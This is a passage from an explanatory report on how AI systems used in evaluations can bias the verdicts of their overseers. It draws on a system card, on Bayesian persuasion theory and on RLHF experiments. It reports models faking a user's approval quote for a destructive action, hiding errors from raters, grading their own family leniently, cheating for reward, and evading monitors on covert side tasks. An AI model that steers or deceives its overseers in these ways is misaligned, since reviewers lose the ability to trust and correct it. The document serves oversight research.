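# Risks of AI systems that shape the judgments of their own overseers

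## What it means for an AI system to shape its overseers' judgments

Developers, outside evaluators and regulators review AI systems before and after release. These reviews determine whether a system goes on sale, stays in use or goes back for more training. AI systems now do much of the work, including running tests, scoring answers, summarising records and commenting on the reviewers' drafts. The system that does the scoring is sometimes closely related to the one under review. Any AI system used in a review can bias the outcome, whether or not it pursues an aim of its own.

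An *overseer* is a person, body or AI model whose *verdict* decides what happens to an AI system. Evaluators, auditors, regulators and graders are all overseers. A verdict may be a score, a finding, an approval or a refusal. The *audited system* is the AI system that the overseer judges.

### One release, from test to approval

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which the AI company Anthropic published on September 1, documents one such review in about 200 pages. Both names refer to the same language model, offered with two levels of safeguards, and this report calls it Mythos 5.1.

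AI systems helped review Mythos 5.1 before it was finished. During reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, read training episodes and flagged those in which Mythos 5.1 had cheated and earned reward for it. On a large family of coding tasks, it flagged about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Older models had also searched the training tasks for loopholes and missed some. Anthropic later found that around half of its computer-use tasks rewarded cheating or left an opening for it, partly, it said, because less capable models had checked them.

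For the main behavioural test, Anthropic then ran about 4,100 sessions in which one AI model, the investigator, staged a situation and probed how Mythos 5.1 behaved in it. People had written most of the 2,100 or so scenario descriptions. The investigator played the users and often invented tools and the results they returned. An *AI judge*, meaning a language model that scores or classifies the output or conduct of AI systems, then read each session and scored it on several dozen dimensions, including fraud and flattery. The judge was Claude Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1. Claude Mythos 5 was also one of the two investigators, and the other was a variant of it.

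A grader model also checked 800 *transcripts*, the records of what an AI agent wrote, reasoned and did during a task, for signs of deliberate underperformance on dangerous tasks. It rated none above 1 out of 10. Another Claude-based investigator compared the evaluated model's internal states with its words. Claude sorted the findings into patterns, which people then reviewed. Experts on the staff read hundreds of transcripts themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed how far Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. It relied mainly on material from Anthropic (scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee) and added a few tests of its own.

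Anthropic gave a draft of its alignment chapter to an instance of Mythos 5 that had access to many of the company's internal chat channels, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything important. Mythos 5 called it "an accurate and unusually candid summary" but had reservations about what the draft included and left out. For example, it said the list of the audit's blind spots didn't mention that the audit had covered certain rare but serious behaviours only thinly. Anthropic published the review, agreed with its broad conclusions, responded to the reservations, and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low.

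Mythos 5 had therefore staged the tests, judged them and reviewed the write-up. In its review, it correctly noted that it was a different model from the ones under evaluation, but it was the same model as the judge. This kind of review has become routine. Anthropic also had a Claude model review the assessment in its June 2026 system card, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section for the same purpose.

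### Four channels

An audited system can shape its overseers' judgments through its own answers and explanations. Biology experts worked with Mythos 5.1 to judge how much it could help someone build a weapon. It gave them optimistic plans and assured them that practical obstacles were no problem, until they challenged it. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of the errors. An expert who believed these assurances would have rated the model more dangerous than it was, so influence does not always favour the audited system.

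An AI assistant can shape a person's judgment by summarising evidence for them. When Claude sorted the findings about the model's internal states, it decided which ones belonged together before any human reviewer looked at the groups. Its opinion on the draft chapter had a similar role for anyone deciding whether to trust the chapter.

An AI judge scored the 4,100 sessions on dozens of dimensions. No person read most of the sessions closely enough to score them that way, so people who rely on the averages inherit any biases the judge has.

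An AI system can shape its overseers' judgments by building or repairing the tests they rely on. The investigator model decided how each scenario unfolded, and weaker models decided which training tasks counted as free of loopholes. Claude models also played the targets when Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual restraints could run a political influence campaign. The scores reached the range Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier. The company still classified the result as inconclusive, partly because tests with simulated users cannot establish whether real people would come to trust the model.

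Blocking one channel of influence can leave the others open. For example, hiding the audited system's explanations from human reviewers does not correct a lenient AI judge.

### What counts as influence

The *influence effect* is the change in the chance of a given verdict, on the same case, when an AI system's input reaches the overseer:

influence effect = P(verdict | case, with the AI input) − P(verdict | case, without it)

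Suppose reviewers working alone approve a flawed system 20% of the time, and reviewers who first read an AI-written summary approve it 35% of the time. The influence effect on approval is 15 percentage points. Because the system is flawed, all the extra approvals are *false approvals*, verdicts that pass a system or action that should have failed. If the summary had lowered the approval rate instead, it would still have influenced reviewers, but for the better. Telling good influence from bad requires the *ground truth*, which is the correct verdict on the case, known independently of the overseer.

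In a small experiment, Anthropic had its models grade transcripts of unacceptable conduct that the instructions attributed either to Claude or to another company's model. Mythos 5.1 graded the same transcripts about 0.1 points more leniently on a ten-point scale when they were attributed to Claude. This resembles *self-preference*, an AI judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show the bias clearly, so Mythos 5, the judge in the audit, had not clearly shown it. The finding matters more for later reviews, if Mythos 5.1 becomes the judge.

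Unlike an influence effect, which belongs to a single case, *capture* is a lasting tilt of an overseer towards the interests or viewpoint of the party it oversees, and it can happen without AI. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported reactions to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to embed outside evaluators inside AI companies. The law scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, described auditors who get a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Companies can also affect findings openly. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had been able to review and edit METR's summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 before METR signed off on it. It is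 an open question whether daily work with an AI assistant could tilt an auditor as office friendships do.

Falsified evidence is a different problem from evidence that is given the wrong weight. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught a case in which a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and the model satisfied the check with a quotation that the user had never written. The check would have been right to rely on the quotation if it had been real.

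A system that behaves differently under test is also not influencing its overseers in the sense used here. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, give the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed the car's performance during them. AI models can do something similar without an engineer's help. Krywko reported that the research group Transluce varied only the identity of the person a model believed it was talking to, and found that answers to AI company employees tended to be more cautious, though the effects were small on average. Anthropic's figures, examined by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, put 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 at or above the score at which the model's sense of being tested appears to shape a concrete choice, compared with 35%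 for Mythos 5.1. An AI judge assigned those scores, so a bias in the judge would distort the measurement of this related problem too.

Falsified evidence and test-specific behaviour change what the overseer sees, so even a fair reader would be misled. Influence changes how the overseer weighs a record that is still available to read. A competent reviewer who has had no contact with the AI input can check for influence by judging the same file. If that reviewer reaches the right verdict and the first one did not, influence is the more likely explanation. A summary that drops a caveat is a borderline case because it changes what its reader sees, but it counts as influence because the full record would still correct the reader's mistake.

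An AI system can shape its overseers' judgments without intending to. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 often states guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, and exaggerates how complete its work is. An overseer who relies on a summary with those faults may approve something unsafe, even though no system was trying to get it approved. The 0.1-point leniency towards Claude's transcripts could also arise without loyalty, since an unnoticed by-product of training would have the same effect on the score.

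### The threat model in Anthropic's April 2026 report

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the model Claude Mythos Preview, assesses the risk that AI models used heavily by powerful organisations might use their access to "adversely influence decision-making", insert and exploit security vulnerabilities, or take other actions that make later harm more likely. Its example is a model that alters the results of AI safety research. Anthropic prioritised versions of the threat that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half in relative terms.

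Anthropic considered such harm very unlikely where models cannot reliably carry out complex technical work and people review everything closely, but expected more risk where models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with little oversight. It rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models. By August it had raised its rating for misalignment risk to low, citing uncertainty after models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests.

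The threat model covers intended harm and some unintended harm. It includes harm that arises as a side effect of a misaligned action but excludes "honest mistakes", which rules out the careless summary and probably the slightly lenient judge. None of its six specific pathways is about swaying an evaluator as such. The closest two are diffuse and targeted undermining of safety research. The other four are code backdoors, poisoned training data, a model escaping with its own weights, and unauthorised copies running inside the company. The analysis also leaves out risks from use outside Anthropic, because the company had not released the model for general access. The general wording would cover a regulator or audit firm that relies on such a model, but the report does not assess that case.

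Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, argued as a separate claim for the model's "inability to undermine the alignment assessment", first citing its limited reliability on complex tasks. An argument from inability weakens as models improve. Mythos 5.1 is the first model to do better than Mythos Preview on Anthropic's tests of covert capability. In one setting, it completed hidden side tasks without detection in 22% of attempts, compared with 15% for Mythos Preview, which faced an older monitor. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly more able to undermine its oversight. Even a sound argument of this kind covers only sabotage, so it does not address the risk that an AI judge makes honest mistakes.

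### Is this a separate kind of harm?

One reason to treat the shaping of overseers' judgments as a separate risk is that a flaw in the review can let through anything the review was meant to stop, including fraud, weapons assistance and cyberattacks. A flaw that makes a model helpful to fraudsters has a narrower effect. In Anthropic's audit, for example, one AI judge scores every session on nearly every dimension, so if that judge is too lenient, the leniency can affect scores for sessions on any subject.

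The same error can also recur across sessions. If scores scatter randomly around the right value with standard deviation σ, the average over n independent sessions has a random error of about σ/√n, but a leniency b that every session shares stays at b however large n grows. With a scatter of 2 points and 4,100 sessions, the random error is about 0.03 points, and a shared leniency of 0.1 points would be about three times as large. A confidence interval computed from the scores would not reveal it. Some shared bias cancels out when models are compared, which is the main use Anthropic sees for the audit scores. A judge that is equally lenient toward every Claude model doesn't change their ranking. That leniency could still bias an absolute finding such as "low" risk, although Anthropic also bases that finding on other evidence.

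*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when needed. It argues that to intervene, overseers must understand that action is needed and have enough control to take it. An AI system that shapes its overseers' judgments damages their understanding but leaves their control intact, so the oversight looks sound from outside. Experience at Anthropic gives this some support. Outside evaluators, not the company's own evaluations, caught both the recent cybersecurity incidents and a case in which Mythos 5.1 read files outside its test environment. That points to gaps in internal testing, though it does not show that AI influence caused them.

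A sceptic can answer that these problems are familiar and already have names. *Automation bias* is a person's tendency to follow a machine's advice when available evidence contradicts it. *Reward hacking* is when a system scores well by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and persuasion is older than either. Gasser and colleagues trace the general pattern to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that people who know how they are assessed start to optimise the metric and lose sight of its purpose. They find AI unusual because no human has to study the test and design the adaptation. They propose institutional remedies, such as expiry dates for benchmarks and several evaluators with different incentives, which an organisation could adopt without any new vocabulary.

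The sceptic is right that the term adds no new mechanism, but it covers cases that the older names miss. In the experiment with the Claude label, the score changed with the label. This was not automation bias, because no person received advice. The transcript was the same under both labels, so its text did not persuade the grader to score it differently, and its author had not exploited a flaw in the scoring. Self-preference could be added to the list of older names, but the list will grow as researchers find more mechanisms. All of these mechanisms shift a verdict, and the influence effect measures that shift on one scale, whatever its cause. The term also makes the overseer something to test, which is close to what Gasser and colleagues want when they ask that measurement systems themselves be governed.

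Even if influence over overseers is treated as a separate risk, it should not be counted as an additional one, because a biased verdict on a safe system lets no harm through. The extra expected harm from influence is roughly p × Δ × H, where p is the probability that the system should fail review, Δ is the increase in the false approval rate for such systems, and H is the harm a wrongly approved system causes. If p is 5% and Δ is 15 percentage points, influence adds a false approval in 0.75% of reviews. Whether that is tolerable depends almost entirely on H and on what other checks could prevent harm after approval.

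Δ in turn depends on how the overseer decides. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's next release, complained that the company's risk ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes" because it gathers a lot of data and then forms an overall impression. He thought most of the resulting decisions were good, but asked what number would have triggered the higher biology threshold. A reassuring summary or a favourable AI review can strongly influence an overall impression. They have much less influence when a pass mark is fixed in advance, although a lenient AI judge can still lift a score over it.

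## Theory: how a rational reviewer can be steered

A pass mark fixed in advance gives little protection if someone who wants the system approved also designs the test. Economists have a standard model of this problem, from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). It shows that, under fairly mild conditions, a person who controls what evidence exists can sway a decision maker who reasons perfectly and knows what that person is trying to do.

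In their model, a *sender* chooses a test, which sets how likely each result is under each possible truth. The *receiver* sees the test's design and its result. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and takes the action that then looks best to her. The sender cannot lie to her or pay her.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor faces a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict 30% after a perfect one. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminating result then means exactly a 50% chance of guilt, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that half of those she convicts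 are innocent.

### A reviewer who approves at 90% confidence

Suppose the receiver is a reviewer of AI systems. She believes that 80% of the systems she reviews are safe, and she approves a system only when she is at least 90% confident that it is safe. So she refuses every system if she has no test, but a perfect test would let her approve the 80% that are safe.

The designer of the test wants as many approvals as possible, so every safe system passes, and so does a fraction q of the unsafe ones. After a pass, the reviewer's confidence is

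P(safe | pass) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2q)

She approves if this is at least 0.9, which requires

0.8 ≥ 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2q) = 0.72 + 0.18q

q ≤ 0.08 / 0.18 = 4/9, or about 44%

The designer sets q at that limit, so the share of systems approved is 0.8 + 0.2 × 4/9 = 8/9, or about 89%. Of every 900 systems, 720 are safe and 180 are not. All 720 safe systems pass, along with 80 unsafe ones, so exactly 90% of the 800 approved systems are safe.

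The reviewer makes no mistake in approving every system that passes. She knows that 44% of unsafe systems get through, but a pass still meets her standard of 90% confidence. Yet the test leaves her no better off than if she had refused every system. Requiring 90% confidence means treating one false approval as nine times as bad as one correct approval is good, so the 80 false approvals exactly cancel out the 720 correct ones. A perfect test would have given her the 720 correct approvals without the 80 false ones.

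The only constraint Bayes' rule imposes on the designer is that the reviewer's possible beliefs after the test must average out to her belief before it. Here she ends at 90% confidence eight times in nine and at zero once in nine, which averages 80%. The designer puts all the bad news into the fails, which does the designer no harm because the reviewer was going to refuse those systems anyway.

This kind of influence is hard to detect afterwards because a second reviewer who reads the same results will reach the same verdict. Someone has to run a different test to find it. The math is the same whether or not the designer means to mislead.

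### Which assumptions carry the result

The yes-or-no verdict matters most, because the designer gains by moving the reviewer's beliefs just across a threshold. If she instead let each system serve a number of users proportional to her confidence in it, no test could raise the total number of users, because her average confidence stays at 80% whatever the test's design.

The reviewer must also start out inclined to refuse. If she began at 92% confidence, the designer would do best with a test that every system passes, and all the unsafe ones would get through. She must also have no other evidence, since an independent test could overturn a pass that had only just raised her confidence to 90%.

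Knowing the test's design, on the other hand, protects her. If she believes that the test passes 10% of unsafe systems when it really passes 90%, she will be about 98% confident that any system that passes is safe. She will then approve 98% of all systems, including 90% of the unsafe ones. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) covers the intermediate case, where the receiver has to learn the design from results over repeated rounds.

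Kamenica and Gentzkow support the assumption of honest reporting, which sounds like the least realistic one, with the example of drug trials. Sponsors must submit the trial design to the US regulator before they gather any data. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender who cannot make such a commitment never gains more than one who can, so 89% is a ceiling for a rational reviewer who knows the rules. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines reports that an interested party sometimes writes. In the example here, if that happened more than four times in nine, a pass would no longer persuade the reviewer, even if the official test were perfect.

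In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) apply the model to an AI adviser and a person who must answer a list of yes-or-no questions. The person wants correct answers, and the AI wants as many "yes" answers as possible. They prove that advice designed purely for the AI's purposes can remove at most half of the errors the person would have made alone. Someone who expected to get 7 of 10 items right could reach 8.5 at best. If the items are statistically independent, the advice doesn't help at all, much as the reviewer gained nothing from her test. A truthful AI adviser with its own goal can therefore be of little use.

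### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People who rate an AI agent's work often see a final answer or a log, and they don't know how the agent tends to behave when they aren't looking. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how this affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce what human raters approve of.

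In their model, a rater compares two records, forms a belief about what really happened in each case, and tends to choose the one that seems to have gone better. The training algorithm treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything. Given enough comparisons, it therefore favours the agent with the highest *apparent* value. For any way of behaving, which researchers call a policy,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

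Suppose no truly best policy has the highest apparent value. The policy that RLHF selects then has a higher apparent value than a best policy and a lower true value. By the equation, raters must overestimate it more than the best policy, or underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the extra overestimation *deceptive inflation*, and use *overjustification* for cases where an agent gives up true value to avoid being underrated. Their proof requires only that the same events always leave the same record. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality: a worse policy can look best only if evaluation errors favour it by at least as much as it loses in true value.

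Lang and colleagues give an example of each failure, in which an agent installs software and the rater sees only the log.

- **Hiding errors.** The agent can try to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics chips, and the attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10 points, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. The agent can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or never tried.
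- **Showing off.** The agent can try to install NumPy, a mathematics library, again with even odds. Success is worth 5 points and failure −1. The normal log records only errors, and the rater gives just a 10% chance that silence means success. The agent can print a long log to prove that it succeeded, but the rater dislikes reading it, which costs a point.

With these illustrative values, the formulas give:

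| Task | What the agent does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | Installs with the normal log | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| CUDA | Installs and hides any errors | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| CUDA | Does not try | 0 | −3.0 |
| NumPy | Installs with the normal log | 2.0 | −0.25 |
| NumPy | Installs with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| NumPy | Does not try | 0 | 0.5 |

RLHF selects the highest apparent value for each task, so the agent learns to hide CUDA errors and to print the long NumPy log. Printing the log does leave the rater better informed, but Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

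More suspicion would fix the CUDA case only if the rater believed that a silent log hid a failure more than five times in six. That much suspicion creates another problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should not attempt it, and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The rater then scores not trying at −5.4 points on average, while an honest attempt averages −3.5. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because doing nothing looks like a cover-up.

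When Lang and colleagues trained simple agents with simulated raters, the agents switched behaviour almost exactly where the formulas predicted. Training that accounted for what the rater couldn't see found the best policy in three of four test cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. But the training algorithm had to know what the rater would believe on seeing each log, and nobody knows this about real people. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) generalises this part of the model. Even perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs can be insufficient to work out what the rater values. For example, a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no amount of feedback can reveal how the rater would value each case.

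The two theories appear to conflict. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew the agent's policy exactly would judge it correctly on average, so the distortion would vanish. Kamenica and Gentzkow's reviewer has the equivalent knowledge and still approves 44% of unsafe systems. Her beliefs are also correct on average, but the designer gains because she has to turn them into yes-or-no verdicts. Better-informed raters could therefore fix a training signal and still leave a release decision open to steering.

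Lang and colleagues do not consider an agent that tells raters how well it did, though this is an obvious way to steer them. Their raters see traces of events but never the agent's own account of them. Lang and colleagues also assume that raters weigh expected values consistently, which they concede is unrealistic.

### Overseers whose standards change

The raters in that model can be wrong about the facts, but what they want never changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. A reward function scores each thing an AI system does. In the paper's model, the score depends on the person's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the AI system can change.

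Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He scores this at −100 at first, but at +100 once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist. If the system maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each step, showing him the theories loses 100 points on the first step and gains 100 on every later one. The system is ahead by the third step, so over any longer period its best plan is to convert him. The original Bob would never want to see such material, even if he later became a believer, while the converted Bob would always want to. No policy is best by both standards, which Carroll and colleagues call *normative ambiguity*.

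An overseer can be in Bob's position. For example, an auditor might mark down AI-drafted findings at first but come to prefer them after a year of working with an AI assistant. An instruction to do what she approves of doesn't specify whether her earlier or later standards apply. If her approval at each moment counts, the assistant gains by changing her standards early. Counting only her final approval is worse, because her original objections are then ignored. Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary RLHF for language models close to this case, since raters judge a response after reading it and the response can flatter them or hide things from them.

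Holding the assistant to the auditor's original standards has risks, even though it seems safer. If she had good reasons to change her mind, the assistant would keep working against her better judgment. If she was already captured when training began, the original standards would preserve the capture. Retraining on her current views wouldn't necessarily help, because she would express the same tilted preferences again.

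Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find none that works everywhere. Optimizing only for the next step removes some incentives to influence people but not all of them. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks immediately and loses people's trust only later, so the system still has an incentive to use it. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every possible version of the person would prefer it to the AI system doing nothing. In Bob's case, this rules out every policy except doing nothing.

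The formal model also cannot distinguish corruption from education. Carroll and colleagues show that the same numbers can describe both harmful influence and influence that most people would welcome. An assistant that teaches an auditor to recognise a real security flaw changes what she approves, just as one that wears down her standards does. The ambiguity is easier to resolve when she is judging a question of fact. Whether a model leaked a password has a correct answer that doesn't depend on her state of mind, so comparing her judgments with the ground truth can show whether she was right before or after the influence. The ambiguity remains in full for questions without such an answer, such as whether a 1% risk of a leak is acceptable.

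### When competing parties reveal the truth

Courts and regulators have long relied on biased sources, and older theory explains why this can work. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines parties who try to influence a decision by providing information that the decision maker can verify.

A sufficiently shrewd reviewer may not need competition between interested parties. Suppose that developers know whether their system's error rate is low, medium or high, and can prove it if they choose. Those with a low rate disclose it. Those with a medium rate then disclose theirs too, so that nobody mistakes it for a high one. Only developers with a high rate stay silent, so a reviewer who assumes the worst about silence will be right. This works only if she knows which facts matter and what the developer wants. Milgrom and Roberts find that if she doesn't,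 competition between the parties is not generally enough to make up for it. The most relevant exception is when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Each then has a reason to reveal what the other would leave out, and the reviewer needs less knowledge and less shrewdness. Researchers who propose having AI advisers debate each other in front of a judge hope for the same effect.

Scepticism about silence doesn't help the reviewer in the 80% example, because the designer hides nothing and the missing facts were never measured. A rival tester can supply them. Suppose a second party wants as few approvals as possible and can run any test on the same systems. It can run a perfect test, which holds approvals down to the 80% of systems that are safe. The original designer can guarantee 80% in the same way. Neither will accept a worse outcome, so the reviewer learns which systems are safe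 and the false approvals disappear. If the second tester also wanted approvals, it would have no reason to add anything and the 44% could stand.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, found that more competition tends to bring out more information when each party is free to choose any test, including one closely tied to its rivals' results. They concluded in *Competition in Persuasion* (2017) that the effect of competition is ambiguous without a condition of that kind. An outside evaluator doesn't have that freedom if they can only query a finished model while its developer can inspect the training data and internal states.

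*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) offers a weaker condition, under which AI advisers need not be direct opponents. If some weighted average of the advisers' goals comes close to the user's own, competition between them can serve the user about as well as a perfectly aligned adviser would. In tests on film recommendations and ethical judgments, variations of a single prompt produced goals whose weighted average came close to the target, though no single one matched it well. But a panel of AI judges that all favour the same developer's models would not meet the condition, however many members it had.

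Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, tested some of this theory on people in a laboratory. Senders acting alone chose a noisy test, as Kamenica and Gentzkow predict, and receivers followed its recommendation. Two competing senders together revealed more, though not everything. So the mechanism also works on people who aren't ideal reasoners, at least in a simple game whose rules everyone knows.

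Theory can't show how large the effect is in real reviews. The 44% depends entirely on the example's two numbers, the reviewer's initial confidence of 80% and the 90% she requires for approval. If she required 99%, only 4% of unsafe systems could get through. If she still required 90% but started at 88%, the figure would rise to 81%. Real reviewers seldom state either number, and they may be more gullible or more stubborn than Bayes' rule allows. Experiments that train models against human raters and then check the answers independently can begin to measure the effect.

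## Training experiments: do models learn to win over their graders?

In RLHF, people with limited time rate a sample of answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their ratings. The model in training then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds more common. If raters tend to approve confident answers, the reward model learns to give confident answers higher scores, whether or not they are right.

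Suppose half of a model's answers include an impressive quotation, and these answers are correct as often as the rest. Raters approve 70% of the answers with quotations and 50% of those without. If each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their approval, the share with quotations grows from 50% to 58% after one round and 84% after five. Over those five rounds, average approval rises from 60% to 67%, so a developer who tracked only approval would think the model had improved, even though its accuracy hadn't changed.

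### Raters with three minutes or ten

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in real people. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write Python programs, then compared how well people could judge each model's output from before and after training.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but at about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it was too long to read closely in that time. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write tests for it. The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students, and they earned more for correct verdicts.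 The ground truth came from readers without a time limit and from the programming benchmark's own tests, about 34 per problem.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots' answers, and the task-specific one on people's ratings of arguments about reading passages. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest benchmark tests, because people in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. This crude reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

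| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up less accurate than chance.

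The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Since the reading task offered just two answers, the model must have backed the same wrong answer both times, and only its argument differed. The reading figures therefore come close to measuring the argument's influence alone. Replacing the argument from before training with the one from after made people about 24 percentage points more likely to approve the same mistake.

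Before training, the model often argued for wrong answers with irrelevant evidence, or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, it invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and kept its arguments consistent. Its programs became harder to read but passed the tests that raters wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but 26.8% of the benchmark tests for its problem. The untrained model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark tests.

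Raters used the full three minutes in the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so laziness doesn't explain their errors in judgment. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

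Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting faulty code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model.

### Problems in the code

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) examined the code behind the experiment and found that the reward model in the reading task was not given the passage. It scored each argument using only the question and the two possible answers, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it against the passage.

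The model in training didn't see much of the passage either, because the code cut it to 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare the cut and full versions, and it judged that nearly nine in ten of the cut passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. In their runs of the original code, the trained models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time. With no way to find the right answer, a model could raise its score only by arguing more persuasively.

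The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues then re-ran the reading task with the general reward model. When they used the original code, the reward rose while accuracy fell, as in the original experiment. They then gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, had the model reason before answering, and revised the instructions to the reward model. With these changes, accuracy rose along with the reward, reaching more than 70%, compared with about 50% after training in the original experiment.

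However, the missing text doesn't fully explain the original result. When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so something about the older model or its instructions must also have contributed. The test was stricter than it needed to be, because it counted a run as reward hacking only if accuracy fell. It would have missed a model that became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed flat, which is roughly what Wen and colleagues had reported.

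Chandna and colleagues had a tight computing budget and did not repeat the original study's human ratings, task-specific reading experiment or programming training, so those parts have not been retested. They said they would be somewhat surprised if the cut-off text accounted for most of the programming result. The programming half of the study is therefore the stronger one, though its result comes from ten raters and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

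Members of the original team replied that the reward models' flaws were part of the design. They said they withheld the passage to imitate real raters, who can't check a long article for every answer. They also said that cutting text is common in training software, and that they had never prompted, trained or rewarded a model to deceive people. They conceded that intention is a matter of degree and that people could disagree about where to draw the line. Chandna and colleagues had objected that the paper mentioned neither the missing passage nor the cuts, and that it presented its method as a standard one.

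Despite this exchange, the finding that people approved more wrong answers after the training still holds, but it now supports a narrower claim. The reading experiment shows what can happen when a grader has no way to check an answer, which is an extreme case of the partial view that Lang and colleagues analysed in theory. It no longer shows that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues nevertheless consider it clear that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from their users.

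### How sycophancy spreads

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with people or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Raters may reward it simply because they enjoy it. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long-winded or sycophantic, and a model became more sycophantic after it was trained to be helpful.

Sycophancy can also spread without anyone rewarding it directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the process with an equation that biologists use for natural selection:

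change in the average level of a trait = Cov(ω, s)

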